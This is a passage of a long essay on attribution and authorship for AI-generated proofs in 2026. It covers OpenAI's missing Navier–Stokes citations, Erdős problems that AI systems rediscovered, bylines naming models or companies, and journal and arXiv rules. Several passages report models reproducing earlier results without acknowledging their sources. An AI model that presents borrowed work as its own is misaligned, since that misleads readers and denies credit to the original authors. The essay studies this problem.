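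OpenAI corrected this omission within two days. On 10 September Público's *OpenAI rectifica y cita las contribuciones de dos matemáticos españoles* (2026) reported that the company now cited the two mathematicians. The same day the European Mathematical Society published its *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026), which called the solution a milestone but stressed that it built on earlier work. The statement described OpenAI's strategy as "closely related" to the one that Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Zheng had suggested, and pointed to references 6 to 8 in OpenAI's paper. In the first version those references were a regularity theorem, a paper by Euler and the official problem statement, so the society must have been reading a revised version.

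The two Spanish mathematicians welcomed the recognition and said that they had not contacted OpenAI or heard from it, according to Diario de León's *Los matemáticos españoles celebran el reconocimiento de OpenAI* (2026). The headline of Europa Press' *Luis Martínez Zoroa, clave en la resolución de uno de los Problemas* (2026) quotes Martínez-Zoroa as saying that plagiarism would be a very strong word. El Debate's *Los matemáticos, ante la resolución del problema Navier-Stokes* (2026) reported that the president of the Royal Spanish Mathematical Society called the AI's dependence on people "very obvious" in this case.

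### How much the proof owes them

Charles Fefferman of Princeton, who wrote the official description of the problem, calls Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. Quanta Magazine reported on the day of the release that both AI-assisted teams relied heavily on the two mathematicians' work. Europa Press' *Claves del programa matemático español en la respuesta de la IA* (2026) goes further and describes the "cascade of layers" as the basis of OpenAI's solution.

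The construction itself gives a less clear picture. OpenAI starts with a single shrinking vortex rather than a cascade. In a ring around the vortex, the force needed to sustain the flow would become infinite, so OpenAI adds rapid pulses whose combined effect cancels the infinite part. The paper credits this use of oscillations to work by Sara Daneri and László Székelyhidi on the Euler equations. Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren of Fudan University studied the vortex construction closely enough to write a readable version. In *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I*, they say they base their construction on OpenAI's manuscript, and they mention Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Zheng only in a list of related works.

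OpenAI's separate proof for unforced Euler looks more like the Spanish programme's layers. It repeatedly adds localised oscillations and corrections to an earlier exact solution, so that the starting velocity stays smooth while the later gradients grow without limit. OpenAI's staff gave this proof to the agents working on Navier–Stokes, so the Spanish programme could have influenced the final result indirectly. However, convex integration also adds oscillations in stages, and a model could have learned the general idea from either that or the Spanish programme.

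Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's main contribution to the proof may therefore be their strategy. They had shown that a person could build a blow-up by hand if they allowed a force, at a time when most specialists were working on something else. That resembles Frey's contribution to Fermat's Last Theorem more than Ribet's. Their theorems were also the closest partial results, as Kummer's once were, which was reason enough to cite them. OpenAI was right to add the citations even if its model had learned nothing from their programme.

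A citation does not show how much a proof depends on the cited work, and the extent of that dependence could have practical consequences in the Navier-Stokes case. According to Europa Press's *Instituto Clay valorará si la solución al problema de Navier-Stokes depende* (2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute will pay particular attention to whether the solution depends "crucially" on earlier findings.

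### Solutions that already existed

A model can also reproduce an entire solution that someone else has published. Most of the evidence for this comes from Thomas Bloom's website of Erdős problems. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president of OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on 11 others. Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation" (TechCrunch, 2025). His site listed the problems as open, which meant only that he did not know of a paper that solved them. GPT-5 had found such papers. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing, and Weil deleted the post.

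Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke described the work more carefully the next month in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025). The site then listed 685 of its 1,105 problems as open, which in practice meant that at least one professional had searched the internet for a solution and found none. Besides complete solutions, Sawhney and Sellke reported finding partial progress in the literature on ten further problems and a misprint in the statement of another. These 11 may be the ones on which Weil had claimed progress. GPT-5 had been useful as a search tool, but Weil had credited it with discoveries made by the people whose papers it found.

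Google DeepMind then tested the site's open problems systematically. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran a research agent called Aletheia on all 700 problems marked open in early December 2025. Aletheia's own checker passed 212 answers, and mathematicians could reach a verdict on 200 of them. They found 137 fundamentally flawed. Another 50 were valid but answered a question that Erdős had not meant to ask, usually because of an ambiguous or faulty problem statement. The remaining 13 answered the right question:

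| What Aletheia did | Problems |
|---|---|
| Solved the whole problem, apparently for the first time | 2 |
| Solved part of the problem, apparently for the first time | 3 |
| Worked out a solution that turned out to exist already | 3 |
| Found an existing solution in the literature | 5 |

Eight of the 13 problems therefore already had published solutions. In five of those cases Aletheia correctly pointed to the existing work, so a better figure for attribution is three out of eight, the share of Aletheia's own solutions that had already been published. Eight is a small sample, and the share could still rise, because the researchers describe their classification as an upper bound on novelty. They once counted nine new solutions instead of five, and the number fell as they and outside experts worked through the literature. Deciding whether a solution was new, and whether it answered the intended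 problem, took them longer than any other step.

For the three rediscoveries, the researchers read through Aletheia's reasoning to make sure it had not taken the solutions directly from the earlier sources. They could not rule out that the model had learned them in training, perhaps through an intermediate text. They call this danger "subconscious plagiarism", meaning the reproduction of knowledge from training without acknowledgment, and add that formal verification does not help with this problem.

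Individual cases show how hard it is to spot the human ideas behind an AI-generated proof. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper answered Erdős's problem 1089, though its authors seem not to have realised this. For problem 397, Aletheia found a simple counterexample, and GPT-5.2 Pro combined with Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, later found the same one. People then noticed that the problem was a variant of one in China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. The systems may have agreed because the counterexample is easy to find or because they had all trained on olympiad problems.

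Some solutions were new but followed earlier arguments closely. Kevin Barreto, who worked on several of these problems with GPT-5.2 Pro, says its answers to three of them appear to draw on work by the number theorist Carl Pomerance. A fourth resembles an informal argument that Wouter van Doorn posted in the discussion on Bloom's site. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives one of the three, problem 728, as an example of a minor open problem that was solved with known methods.

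Later work has mostly warned against reading too much into such figures. The 2026 survey *From Solvers to Research* notes that 13 out of 700 is not a success rate for proving theorems, because some of the 13 came from literature searches and nobody had independently checked that all 700 problems were open. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open problems and a benchmark for rediscovering known results, used AI agents to help audit whether each problem was still open, but still had to remove one in group theory when a later review found that the answer was already in the literature. No comparable count appears to exist for OpenAI's October release.

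The Erdős figures are also weak evidence about the most famous results. If someone had published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 1981, specialists would have noticed. Feng and colleagues suggest that duplication was common on Bloom's site because the solutions were so simple that nobody would have paid attention to them if people had written them. For a famous problem, an AI is more likely to use someone's method without credit in a new proof than to duplicate an existing proof, and uncredited methods are harder to find and count.

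### The Fields medallists' declaration

On 11 September, three days after OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes proof, 25 Fields Medalists published a joint declaration. Their medals date from 1978 (Pierre Deligne) to 2026. Tao (2026) gives the full text in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* and explains that the situation was too urgent to consult as widely as for the Leiden Declaration, another statement on AI in mathematics.

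The medallists object mainly to AI companies using famous problems as benchmarks. They argue that mathematicians value such problems because solving one has usually required a new idea, which others then study, simplify and eventually teach. In two sentences about credit, they say that companies often rush to announce solutions, leaving no time to write them up properly, isolate the new ideas or cite earlier work, which raises "severe attribution and plagiarism questions". They also warn that AI-conceived ideas will never become fully alive unless mathematicians are willing to develop them. The declaration names no company and gives no example of a missing citation.

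OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes paper three days after its agents reached the proof, and added the missing references within another two days. Haste only partly explains the omission. Alpöge and Buckmaster also published in a hurry, but they credited Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa from the start because they knew the field. By Bubeck's account, OpenAI's team lacked that expertise, so an extra month would have helped only if the company had used it to show the paper to a specialist.

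Plagiarism is a harsher charge than a missing citation, and it applies to a company that keeps presenting an idea as its own after learning where the idea came from. OpenAI corrected its paper quickly once the omission became public, as mathematicians expect of each other.

### People forget their sources too

Human mathematicians also absorb ideas without tracing them. Someone may hear a trick in a seminar, forget the speaker, and years later believe they invented it, which psychologists call cryptomnesia. In 1976 a US judge found that George Harrison had subconsciously copied the melody of "He's So Fine" in "My Sweet Lord", and still held him liable. People also repeat old work they have never seen. In 1994 a diabetes journal published a medical researcher's "mathematical model" for measuring the area under a curve, which was the trapezium rule that mathematicians had used for centuries.

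These cases show that people, like machines, can borrow unknowingly. Feng and colleagues maintain that human results are very rarely redundant in the way their model's were, but they give no count. Their explanation, that the Erdős solutions were too simple to attract attention, suggests that people working through the same list would also have repeated some old results.

Still, mathematicians have good reasons to be stricter with a lab. When a person's proof overlaps with an obscure paper, colleagues usually assume the person never read it, and they are usually right. That assumption is much weaker for a model, which may have trained on a large share of published mathematics. Colleagues can also ask a person which talks they attended and whose notes they borrowed, and the question often helps them remember.

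The number of papers also matters. A mathematician who overlooks a source has one paper to correct, but OpenAI released 722 papers on a single day in October. If 5% of them had missed an important source, specialists would have to find the omissions and 36 papers would need correcting.

The same models could do some of this checking before release. GPT-5 and Aletheia both found solutions that professionals had missed, and a literature search takes little effort compared with a search for a proof. The models' searches would not be enough on their own, because people found the earlier solutions to the three problems whose solutions Aletheia had rediscovered. An earlier statement of the same theorem is also easier to find than an earlier use of the same idea under another name. A lab would still need specialists to read the proof, and would have to be willing to delay the announcement until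 they had.

### Caraiani on the Riemann proof

Ana Caraiani takes the broadest view of the human contribution to AI-generated proofs. Мамров reports that she described the Riemann proof to the Financial Times as largely a "victory of human mathematics", because it rests on mathematical structures that people created. In her view, mathematics has always involved building structures and trying to understand them as well as proving results, and it is vital to know both what is true and why.

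Caraiani is right about the foundations. Even stating the Riemann hypothesis requires complex numbers, infinite series and Riemann's way of extending the zeta function to places where its series has no finite sum. But human proofs also build on other people's work, and nobody describes Fermat's Last Theorem as largely a victory for Mazur. Mathematicians customarily credit a theory to the people who built it and a theorem to whoever completed its proof. Caraiani's argument is a good reason to credit earlier work generously, but it does not settle how to divide the credit for the final step between Alpöge and Claude.

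Her general point is also hard to turn into a list of names. McBurnett (2026) notes in *After the heroes* that no human has read through the Lean code, and quotes Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". A program could extract every Mathlib result that the proof uses, and Mathlib's files name the people who wrote them and often the books and papers they followed. For Fermat's Last Theorem, such a list could lead to Ribet and Mazur but would miss Frey and Kummer, because the argument does not need them. The list would also miss the discoverer of any known theorem that the model had proved afresh in its own code.

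In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue that the result is not a proof, because they define a proof as something people can share and understand. The Lean check establishes that the theorem is true whichever definition is used. But their point about understanding matters for attribution, because specialists cannot say whose ideas the Riemann proof relies on until they can follow the argument.

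## Who is named as author

A citation credits the people whose ideas went into a proof. The byline, the list of names under a paper's title, identifies who produced the paper and who takes responsibility for it. Bylines follow scholarly custom and need not match who counts as the author under copyright law. When a person proves a theorem, the same person usually fills both roles. An AI-generated proof separates them, and in 2026 labs and mathematicians tried several ways of writing the byline for such proofs.

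| Result (2026) | Signed or posted by | Others credited |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture, May | OpenAI | Outside mathematicians, in a companion paper |
| Unclonable encryption, July | Ananth and Sahai; Ragavan | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, in both papers |
| Two-thirds of the zeta zeros, August | Claude, later Claude and "Anthropic" | Six people, in a company blog post |
| Navier–Stokes problem, September | OpenAI | Mathematicians and AI models, without names |
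| Riemann hypothesis, November | Levent Alpöge | Claude, in the announcement |
| Cohen–Lenstra conjecture (one case), December | Carlo Pagano and Google DeepMind | DeepMind's agent systems |

### Companies, models and people in the byline

OpenAI is the only named author of its two best-known papers. The table of contents of the Navier–Stokes paper lists no acknowledgements or statement of who did what. The European Mathematical Society named OpenAI as the paper's author but acknowledged that mathematicians and AI models had produced it together. Readers with a question about a particular lemma therefore can't tell which of those mathematicians to ask.

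Groups have published mathematics under a shared name before. Since the 1930s a changing circle of mostly French mathematicians has published textbooks as Nicolas Bourbaki. In 2009 Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, started an open collaboration on his blog, and its members signed their papers D.H.J. Polymath. But both groups were made up of mathematicians who had argued over the text, and anyone could read the Polymath discussion to see who had suggested what. OpenAI's equivalent discussion is in its agents' logs, which are private.

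The question of whom to name as author arose in May with the unit distance paper. Lance Fortnow noted on his blog, Computational Complexity (2026), that Will Sawin of Princeton soon improved OpenAI's result in a paper of his own. Mathematicians often merge a new result and a quick improvement into one paper. Fortnow did not expect that to happen here, and could think of no way to sign a merged paper except as Sawin and OpenAI. Outside mathematicians signed a companion paper verifying the proof. According to Tech Jack Solutions' *AI Math Proof Verification*, they included Thomas Bloom, who had objected to OpenAI's earlier statements about the Erdős problems.

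In August, Anthropic named its model Claude as the sole author of the first version of *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function*. The paper proves that at least 67% of the function's nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2, up from a previous record of about 42%. According to Anthropic, Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to the model. After 650 failed ideas he told it to try again, then mostly sent encouragement while about 60 subagents worked for a day and a half. Alpöge and Ralph Furman, both mathematicians at Anthropic, checked the paper, and their colleague Eric Easley worked with Claude on the Lean version. Two outside experts, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, also examined the paper.

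Two of Anthropic's mathematicians had checked the paper, but the company at first left its name off it. On 13 August Anthropic replaced the paper with a revised version that has "Anthropic" on the line below "Claude". It is unclear from the layout whether the company is a second author or Claude's affiliation. Anthropic also released a companion volume, *How the two-thirds argument was found*, under its own name, although a footnote states that Claude wrote it and that no human wrote or edited any of the text.

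Three months later, the company's most famous result appeared under a person's name. In *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, Pagel (2026) describes a four-page note on Alpöge's website announcing that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis working with Claude. This may be because Alpöge, unlike Sumner, is a professional mathematician who could take part in the work and respond to colleagues about it.

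Pagano's work with Google DeepMind is closer to an ordinary collaboration. Their main paper is about number systems in which factorisation into primes is no longer unique. If we allow multiples of √−5, for example, 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5). A finite collection called the class group measures how badly uniqueness fails. The paper proves one of the predictions Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra made in 1984, that the number of elements in the class group that give the identity when five copies are combined averages exactly two over a large family of these systems.

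Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture*, reports that DeepMind's multi-agent system Cogentic generated the arguments. Pagano, a number theorist at Concordia University and DeepMind who took his doctorate under Lenstra, steered it with help from a second system. According to 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), he was the only human collaborator. His training makes him well placed to answer questions about the result. But the last part of the proof draws on the study of flows on spaces of lattices, which number theorists rarely apply to this subject, so he could have steered the system well and still had much to learn from its output.

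A week earlier, Google had posted six papers from the same system. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day* that no person was involved beyond the initial prompt. If the bylines on those papers named Pagano's equivalent, that would be whoever typed the prompts.

Academics who use a commercial model usually name themselves as the authors and mention the model in the acknowledgements or a short statement. The teams that solved the unclonable encryption problem were unusually frank in crediting the model with the core idea. If a colleague had supplied that idea, the teams would normally be expected to offer them co-authorship.

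Fortnow defends treating released and internal models differently. He argues that a released model is a tool, so a researcher who uses one to answer an open question should disclose its role but need not add the company as a co-author, even if a single prompt was enough. A better reason for the distinction than the release itself is that only OpenAI's staff could run its internal model, so they were its users, just as the researcher is the user of a released one. But that reasoning supports naming the staff who ran the model, and OpenAI named none of them.

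### Shalosh B. Ekhad

Doron Zeilberger, a mathematician at Rutgers University, has listed his computer as a co-author for more than 30 years. He calls it Shalosh B. Ekhad, Hebrew for "three B one", after the AT&T 3B1 he used when he began, and has kept the name for later computers. Ekhad is the sole author of a two-page 1990 paper in the *Journal of Combinatorial Theory* that gives a very short proof of an identity known as Dixon's theorem.

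Many of Ekhad's proofs use a method that Zeilberger developed with Herbert Wilf. Take the fact that the binomial coefficients C(n,k), the numbers in row n of Pascal's triangle, add up to 2ⁿ. Dividing by 2ⁿ gives terms that should add up to 1:

```
F(n,k) = C(n,k) / 2ⁿ
```

The computer looks for a second expression, G, whose differences match those of F:

```
G(n,k) = −C(n,k−1) / 2ⁿ⁺¹
F(n+1,k) − F(n,k) = G(n,k+1) − G(n,k)
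```

Adding the last equation over every k makes the right-hand side cancel to zero, so the terms of F have the same total in every row. The total in row 0 is 1, so every row totals 1, which finishes the proof. Finding G can take a lot of computation, but checking it takes only school algebra.

Journals could print Ekhad's name without much worry because Zeilberger had written the programs and could explain them and correct mistakes. Nobody had to trust an argument that people could not follow. Zeilberger credited Ekhad partly to provoke mathematicians into admitting how much their computers contributed.

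### What journals and arXiv require

An editor applying today's rules would probably reject Ekhad as an author. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals on misconduct, set out the common position in February 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared. Springer Nature, Elsevier and Cambridge University Press, which all publish leading mathematics journals, adopted similar rules that year, as did arXiv. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which publishes the proceedings of several major theoretical computer science conferences, has the most detailed criteria of these organizations. Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* reproduces them.

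| Body | Can AI be an author? | Duties of the human authors |
|---|---|---|
| COPE | No, it "cannot take responsibility for the submitted work" | Disclose which tool they used and how |
| arXiv | No | Take "full responsibility" and report significant use |
| ACM | No, an author must be "an identifiable human being" | Contribute substantially and be accountable |
| Springer Nature (*Inventiones Mathematicae*) | No, because it cannot be accountable | Document the use in the paper |
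| Elsevier (*Advances in Mathematics*) | No | Declare the use in the manuscript |
| Cambridge (*Forum of Mathematics*) | No | Declare and explain the use |

Most of these rules date from when people worried mainly about chatbots writing prose. In its statement, COPE asks authors who use AI to write a manuscript, make images, or collect and analyse data to disclose this in the methods section. Finding a proof doesn't clearly fit any of these uses, and mathematics papers rarely have a methods section.

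The rules also cover models more fully than companies. COPE points out that AI tools cannot declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright agreements because they are not legal entities. A company can do both. ACM does not currently permit collective authorship, so it would have to reject a paper signed only "OpenAI". OpenAI and Anthropic avoided the problem by publishing these papers on their own websites, where no outside editor had to approve the byline.

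In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced the year's main change, a one-year ban for submitting AI-generated material that the author had plainly not checked. FlowingData (2026) quotes him as saying that everyone who signs a paper is fully responsible for its contents, "irrespective of how the contents were generated". According to 404 Media, he said this includes plagiarised passages and incorrect references. One offence is enough for a ban, but MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that a moderator must first flag the paper and a section chair must confirm the evidence, after which the author can appeal. After the ban, arXiv accepts the author's new papers only if they have passed peer review, a restriction that CERN Courier says typically ends after three papers. arXiv normally holds all co-authors jointly responsible, as long as each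 agreed to be listed.

Mathematicians also took positions of their own. The Leiden Declaration, which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, asks individual mathematicians to "affirm the humanity of authorship" and says that credit and responsibility should not go to automated systems. The European Mathematical Society, by contrast, said in September only that questions of authorship and credit would need resolving. Alfes, Nikolaus and Thom (2026), in *AI and Mathematical Research*, went a little further and made it one of their nine principles that authorship and scientific recognition must be rethought. (Thom is the group theorist who challenged OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT.)

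### The accountability argument

The usual argument for barring AI authors runs as follows:

1. An author must be able to answer for errors, approve the final text and accept sanctions for misconduct.
2. An AI model can do none of these things.
3. Therefore an AI model cannot be an author.

Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, bases the argument on moral responsibility, and maintains that scientists keep this responsibility even when AI carries out research independently. Pennock holds that scientists who use such a system have a duty to supervise it carefully, disclose accurately what it contributed, and answer questions from colleagues and the public.

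The second premise is most convincing when applied to sanctions. A one-year ban from arXiv could damage Omar's career, so he has a reason to read his references before he submits. A ban on Claude would give the model no comparable reason, and its users could submit the next paper under another name.

AI models can increasingly do the explaining that colleagues expect from an author. Claude revised its own paper on the zeta function to make the proof clearer. Bryce Kerr, who often questions an AI when he gets stuck on its proofs, told Quanta Magazine that this was "analogous to asking a human author to explain one of their papers". But a model has no obligation to explain a proof or correct its errors, and the version that found the proof may not be available in ten years. Journals also name human authors who die before publication, but surviving co-authors or editors normally take over their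 duties.

Approval is the least convincing of the three requirements. A lab can easily get a model to generate a statement approving a manuscript, but the statement would mean little if the lab had written the prompt to get it. If a model generated an objection to the final text, that would not stop publication unless the lab had agreed to act on it.

The argument is therefore a good reason for every paper to have at least one accountable person or organisation behind it. It is a weaker reason to keep the model's name out of a byline that also includes someone accountable. Zeilberger was accountable for his papers with Ekhad, and nobody was misled about whom to write to.

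### A proof that no named person understands

The Riemann proof is a hard case because Lean has checked every step but nobody has read all the code. Alpöge can approve a new version and accept sanctions, but how far he can answer for an error in the paper depends on the kind of error.

| Possible fault | Can Alpöge answer for it without understanding the proof? |
|---|---|
| An invalid step | Yes, by relying on Lean |
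| A formal statement that isn't the Riemann hypothesis | Yes, by reading the statement and its definitions |
| An unproved assumption added to the code | Yes, because Lean can list the assumptions used |
| A missing credit for someone's idea | Only in part |
| A misleading account of why the theorem is true | No |

He has better reason to trust that the proof is correct than most people who write long papers, who can rely only on their own reading and a reviewer's. A person can be accountable for errors without understanding the argument. It would be odd to disqualify him over accountability when a mathematician can sign a 100-page proof containing a mistake that nobody has noticed.

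Many mathematicians want more from an author than that. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), a set of recommendations to labs drawing on more than 600 survey replies, describes a norm that authors should understand the argument, have verified it themselves and take full responsibility for it. People whose work advances the field also give seminars and answer questions about that work. The recommendations note that AI can now produce arguments that the person who prompted it can neither understand nor verify.

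If understanding is a condition of authorship, the Riemann proof may not have an author yet, and perhaps will not until someone writes a readable version. That person would then be an author of a proof they did not find, much as Ravi became the author of his account of the lab's proof. The alternative is to accept that a person can be the author of something they cannot explain. Mathematicians have come close to accepting this before. In 2005, the *Annals of Mathematics* published Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres, which relied on computer calculations so extensive that the reviewers could say only that they were 99% certain it was correct. But Hales understood the strategy and knew what each program was for, so he could have given the seminar.

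### Objections to leaving the model out

The first objection is that a byline listing only people misstates who found the proof. Readers assume that a paper's sole author had the ideas unless the paper says otherwise. An acknowledgement can correct this, but people leave it out when they cite the paper, and publication databases don't count it. Every later bibliography would credit the theorem to Omar and omit the lab's system.

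Gowers has so far declined to endorse the Leiden Declaration, partly because of its passage on human authorship. Silicon Reckoner's *mathematics is not rational really* reports that he thinks AI should also be eligible for authorship. He asks readers to imagine a more autonomous system that reads the literature and solves many of the problems it finds. Some of that is no longer hypothetical after OpenAI's October release, though people gave the model its task.

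A defender of the rules can reply that the problem is using one list of names both to give credit and to assign responsibility. In 1997 Drummond Rennie and two colleagues proposed that medical journals replace authors with contributors, whose roles the paper would describe, and guarantors, who would vouch for the whole paper. Many journals now print contributions but still use the word "author". A mathematics paper could likewise credit Claude with finding the argument and name Alpöge as its guarantor. This would show readers who did what, including when a guarantor had contributed little else, without suggesting that a model can be held accountable.

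Huiberts, in *AI-assisted Proofs Come with Additional Responsibilities*, complains that a line such as "GPT-6 pro was used to prove Lemma 1, 2, and 3" assigns credit without describing the method. This is a fair criticism of the line as a record of research, but readers can at least learn from it whose lemmas they are, which they can't from a byline alone.

The second objection is that a person who only typed the problem has not earned authorship. ACM requires "substantial and demonstrable intellectual contributions", and copying a famous conjecture into a prompt does not meet that standard. Some papers now on arXiv come from people who gave several agents a conjecture, had another agent check the draft, and then signed the result without being experts in its methods. They are accountable under arXiv's rules, but calling them authors gives them credit for paying for access to the agents.

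Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, proposes subtracting from a paper everything that standard AI tools could reproduce, even if a person did it by hand. Credit would go only to the indispensable human part, such as choosing the problem, reformulating it, creating concepts or taking responsibility for the mathematics. This works well for the person who typed the problem into the AI, who would get very little credit, but it is harsher on everyone else. A lemma that took a mathematician six months could earn her no credit a few months later, when a new model can prove it in an hour, and two committees using different models would give her different amounts of credit. The test makes more sense as a guide to what people should work on next than as a way of deciding who wrote a paper.

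Mathematicians have not always been strict about contribution either. G.H. Hardy and J.E. Littlewood, who wrote about 100 papers together, agreed that it did not matter if one of them had contributed nothing to a paper under both names. Most mathematicians still list authors alphabetically, so the order doesn't show who did more. These habits work between colleagues who trust each other and expect their contributions to even out, but they are harder to apply to a lab with commercial reasons for including or omitting a name. Mills reports Buckmaster's allegation that OpenAI's researcher wanted Alpöge left off a paper because of Alpöge's employer. Bubeck denies this.

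In his October essay for Proofs and Prompts, András Juhász proposes that mathematicians separate their complaints about competition from the need for proper attribution and for care with ideas shared in confidence. He does not excuse OpenAI's alleged failures in attribution and confidentiality, but he thinks such conduct is more common among mathematicians than they like to admit, and says he has to think twice before discussing his own projects. He also sees no clear reason why the public should prefer a purely human solution to an AI-assisted discovery, although a human proof can still have value as an achievement, like a handmade object.

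Juhász's separation is useful for bylines. A mathematician may think OpenAI should never have competed to solve the Navier–Stokes problem and still want the paper to say that OpenAI's model found the proof. Leaving the model out as a protest would make the record less accurate without protecting anyone's ideas. Juhász's comparison with handmade objects also gives people a reason to say how they found a proof, since readers can't value it as a human achievement if the byline doesn't show whether a person or a model found it.

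### Papers with no eligible author

ACM's criteria can exclude everyone involved in a paper, as they would for the August paper on the zeta function. Claude does not qualify because it is not human, and Anthropic does not qualify because it is not an individual. Sumner contributed a request and encouragement. Alpöge and Furman checked the argument, which usually earns thanks rather than authorship. To publish the paper with ACM, Anthropic would have needed someone to do more work on it or accept more credit than they had earned.

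It is better for people to do more work and write their own account of the proof. Alpöge and Furman also wrote a short note for experts that states the proof more concisely, and they could sign that note under any of the rules. A journal could publish such an account, with a sentence on its title page about where the argument came from, and attach the model's paper as a supplement. The people named as authors would then have written the account and be able to explain it.

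Another possibility is to name a person as the proof's editor. Srinivasa Ramanujan left notebooks containing thousands of results, mostly without proofs. Bruce Berndt spent decades proving and explaining them, often with colleagues, and published the work as *Ramanujan's Notebooks*. Readers credit Berndt with that work but not with discovering the formulas. "Edited by" would describe many people who prepare an AI-generated proof for publication better than "by" does, and it would still give readers someone to contact about mistakes.

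## Disclosing what people and AI each did

A disclosure statement describes what each person or AI system contributed, which a byline of names cannot do. Readers can learn from it that a model had the main idea and a person repaired two lemmas, regardless of who is listed as an author. Mathematicians can therefore use disclosure statements without first agreeing on whether an AI may be an author. Disclosure is mainly a matter of scholarly credit, though the same record could help a court decide whether a person wrote a text or conceived an invention.

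### The Leiden Declaration

The best-known call for openness about AI in mathematics is the Leiden Declaration, which came out of a workshop of mathematicians, computer scientists, historians and philosophers in Leiden in September 2025. A working group of 16 drafted it. Silicon Reckoner (2026), the blog of co-author Michael Harris, describes the group's relations to AI as extremely varied. The group published the declaration on 2 June 2026 with the endorsement of the International Mathematical Union. It had 2,616 signatories by 19 June and more than 3,000 by late July.

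One value its authors want to preserve is the transparency of mathematical arguments, so that in principle nobody needs "proprietary knowledge or equipment" to understand them. This applies to the finished argument, so a lab could satisfy it by publishing a readable proof without disclosing how its model found it. But the authors also ask mathematicians to disclose the tools they use, and object to companies announcing results in press releases or blog posts without the information other researchers need to evaluate them.

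The Declaration addresses authors' rights by calling on mathematical societies to draft sample licensing agreements. It says that companies should not train on material without consent and that publishing agreements should let authors opt out. These standards differ, because an opt-out lets a company train on the work of anyone who has said nothing. The Declaration is firmer in reserving credit and responsibility for people, and adds that AI may obscure the collective human labour behind a result but does not replace it.

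In August the European Mathematical Society's executive committee noted a wide range of views on the Leiden Declaration, including in its own discussions. Gowers (2026) took part in the workshop but had not signed the Declaration by 26 July, when he explained his position in *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*. He was very glad that it existed, thought it had done a lot of good, and agreed with almost all of its eleven recommendations to individual mathematicians. His difficulty was that it makes confident assertions about several things he is unsure of.

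Gowers did not know what human authorship would mean for the unit distance problem. People had explained the proof and created the mathematics it used, but nobody had credited the solution to a person, and he thought nobody should. The rule on training data seemed to him to belong to a time when journals were the main way of spreading mathematics, whereas almost everything now appears on arXiv first. Mathematicians are usually delighted when a person learns from their papers, so he wanted a reason for treating a machine differently. He also could not support the Declaration's insistence on peer-reviewed publication, because he has long criticised the journal system.

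Gowers expects mathematicians eventually to care less about whose theorem is whose, and compares theorems to stars, most of which have no name and none of which belongs to an astronomer. For now, he is very much in favour of crediting the ideas that an AI may have used. His view differs from the Declaration's on who should sign a paper, but both would support disclosing where the paper's ideas came from.

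### Google DeepMind's scale and interaction cards

The most detailed scheme for recording what people and AI each did comes from one of the AI labs. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) propose rating each result on two scales, after consulting 11 mathematicians outside their team. They took the idea from the levels engineers use for self-driving cars.

The letter shows how much the AI did. At Level H, people produced the core mathematics, and any AI contribution was minor and something the human author could have supplied. At Level C, people and the AI both made essential contributions. At Level A, the AI generated the core mathematics without essential human intervention.

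Suppose Omar types in a conjecture and the lab's system proves it. The result is Level A, even though he chose the problem. If he also suggests where to look for a counterexample and the solution depends on his suggestion, the result is Level C. If the system only points him to Ines's paper and he then finds the proof himself, the result is Level H, even if he would never have found her paper on his own.

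The number, from 0 to 4, shows how significant the result is, regardless of how anyone found it. Feng and colleagues rated their own results as follows:

| Significance | H: mainly human | C: collaboration | A: essentially autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: suitable for a student contest or exercise | | | Four Erdős problems |
| 1: new, but too slight for a research paper | | | Erdős problem 1051 |
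| 2: publishable in a reputable journal | Two papers | Two papers | One paper, on constants called eigenweights |
| 3: worthy of the top five general journals | | | |
| 4: a landmark, such as Fermat's Last Theorem | | | |

The empty rows show the position in March, before the year's most famous proofs. Level 2 is deliberately broad because almost every paper by a professional mathematician falls within it, and dividing it further would start arguments about human work. An A2 result may therefore not match a typical human paper. Only specialists in the subject can assign the level, so a lab's own rating should carry little weight.

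Since a letter and a number leave out the order of events, the researchers also propose a "Human-AI Interaction Card". One of theirs concerns a paper by Joonkyung Lee and Jaehyeon Seo on independent sets, which are sets of points in a network with no two joined. In simplified form, it reads:

| Who | What they did |
|---|---|
| Human | Asked for a proof of an inequality about independent sets |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | Gave a fully correct solution |
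| Human | Asked for a harder extension, to colourings of networks |
| Aletheia | Outlined a proof, with the crucial ideas and several key lemmas |
| Human | Worked out the details and found new, simpler proofs |

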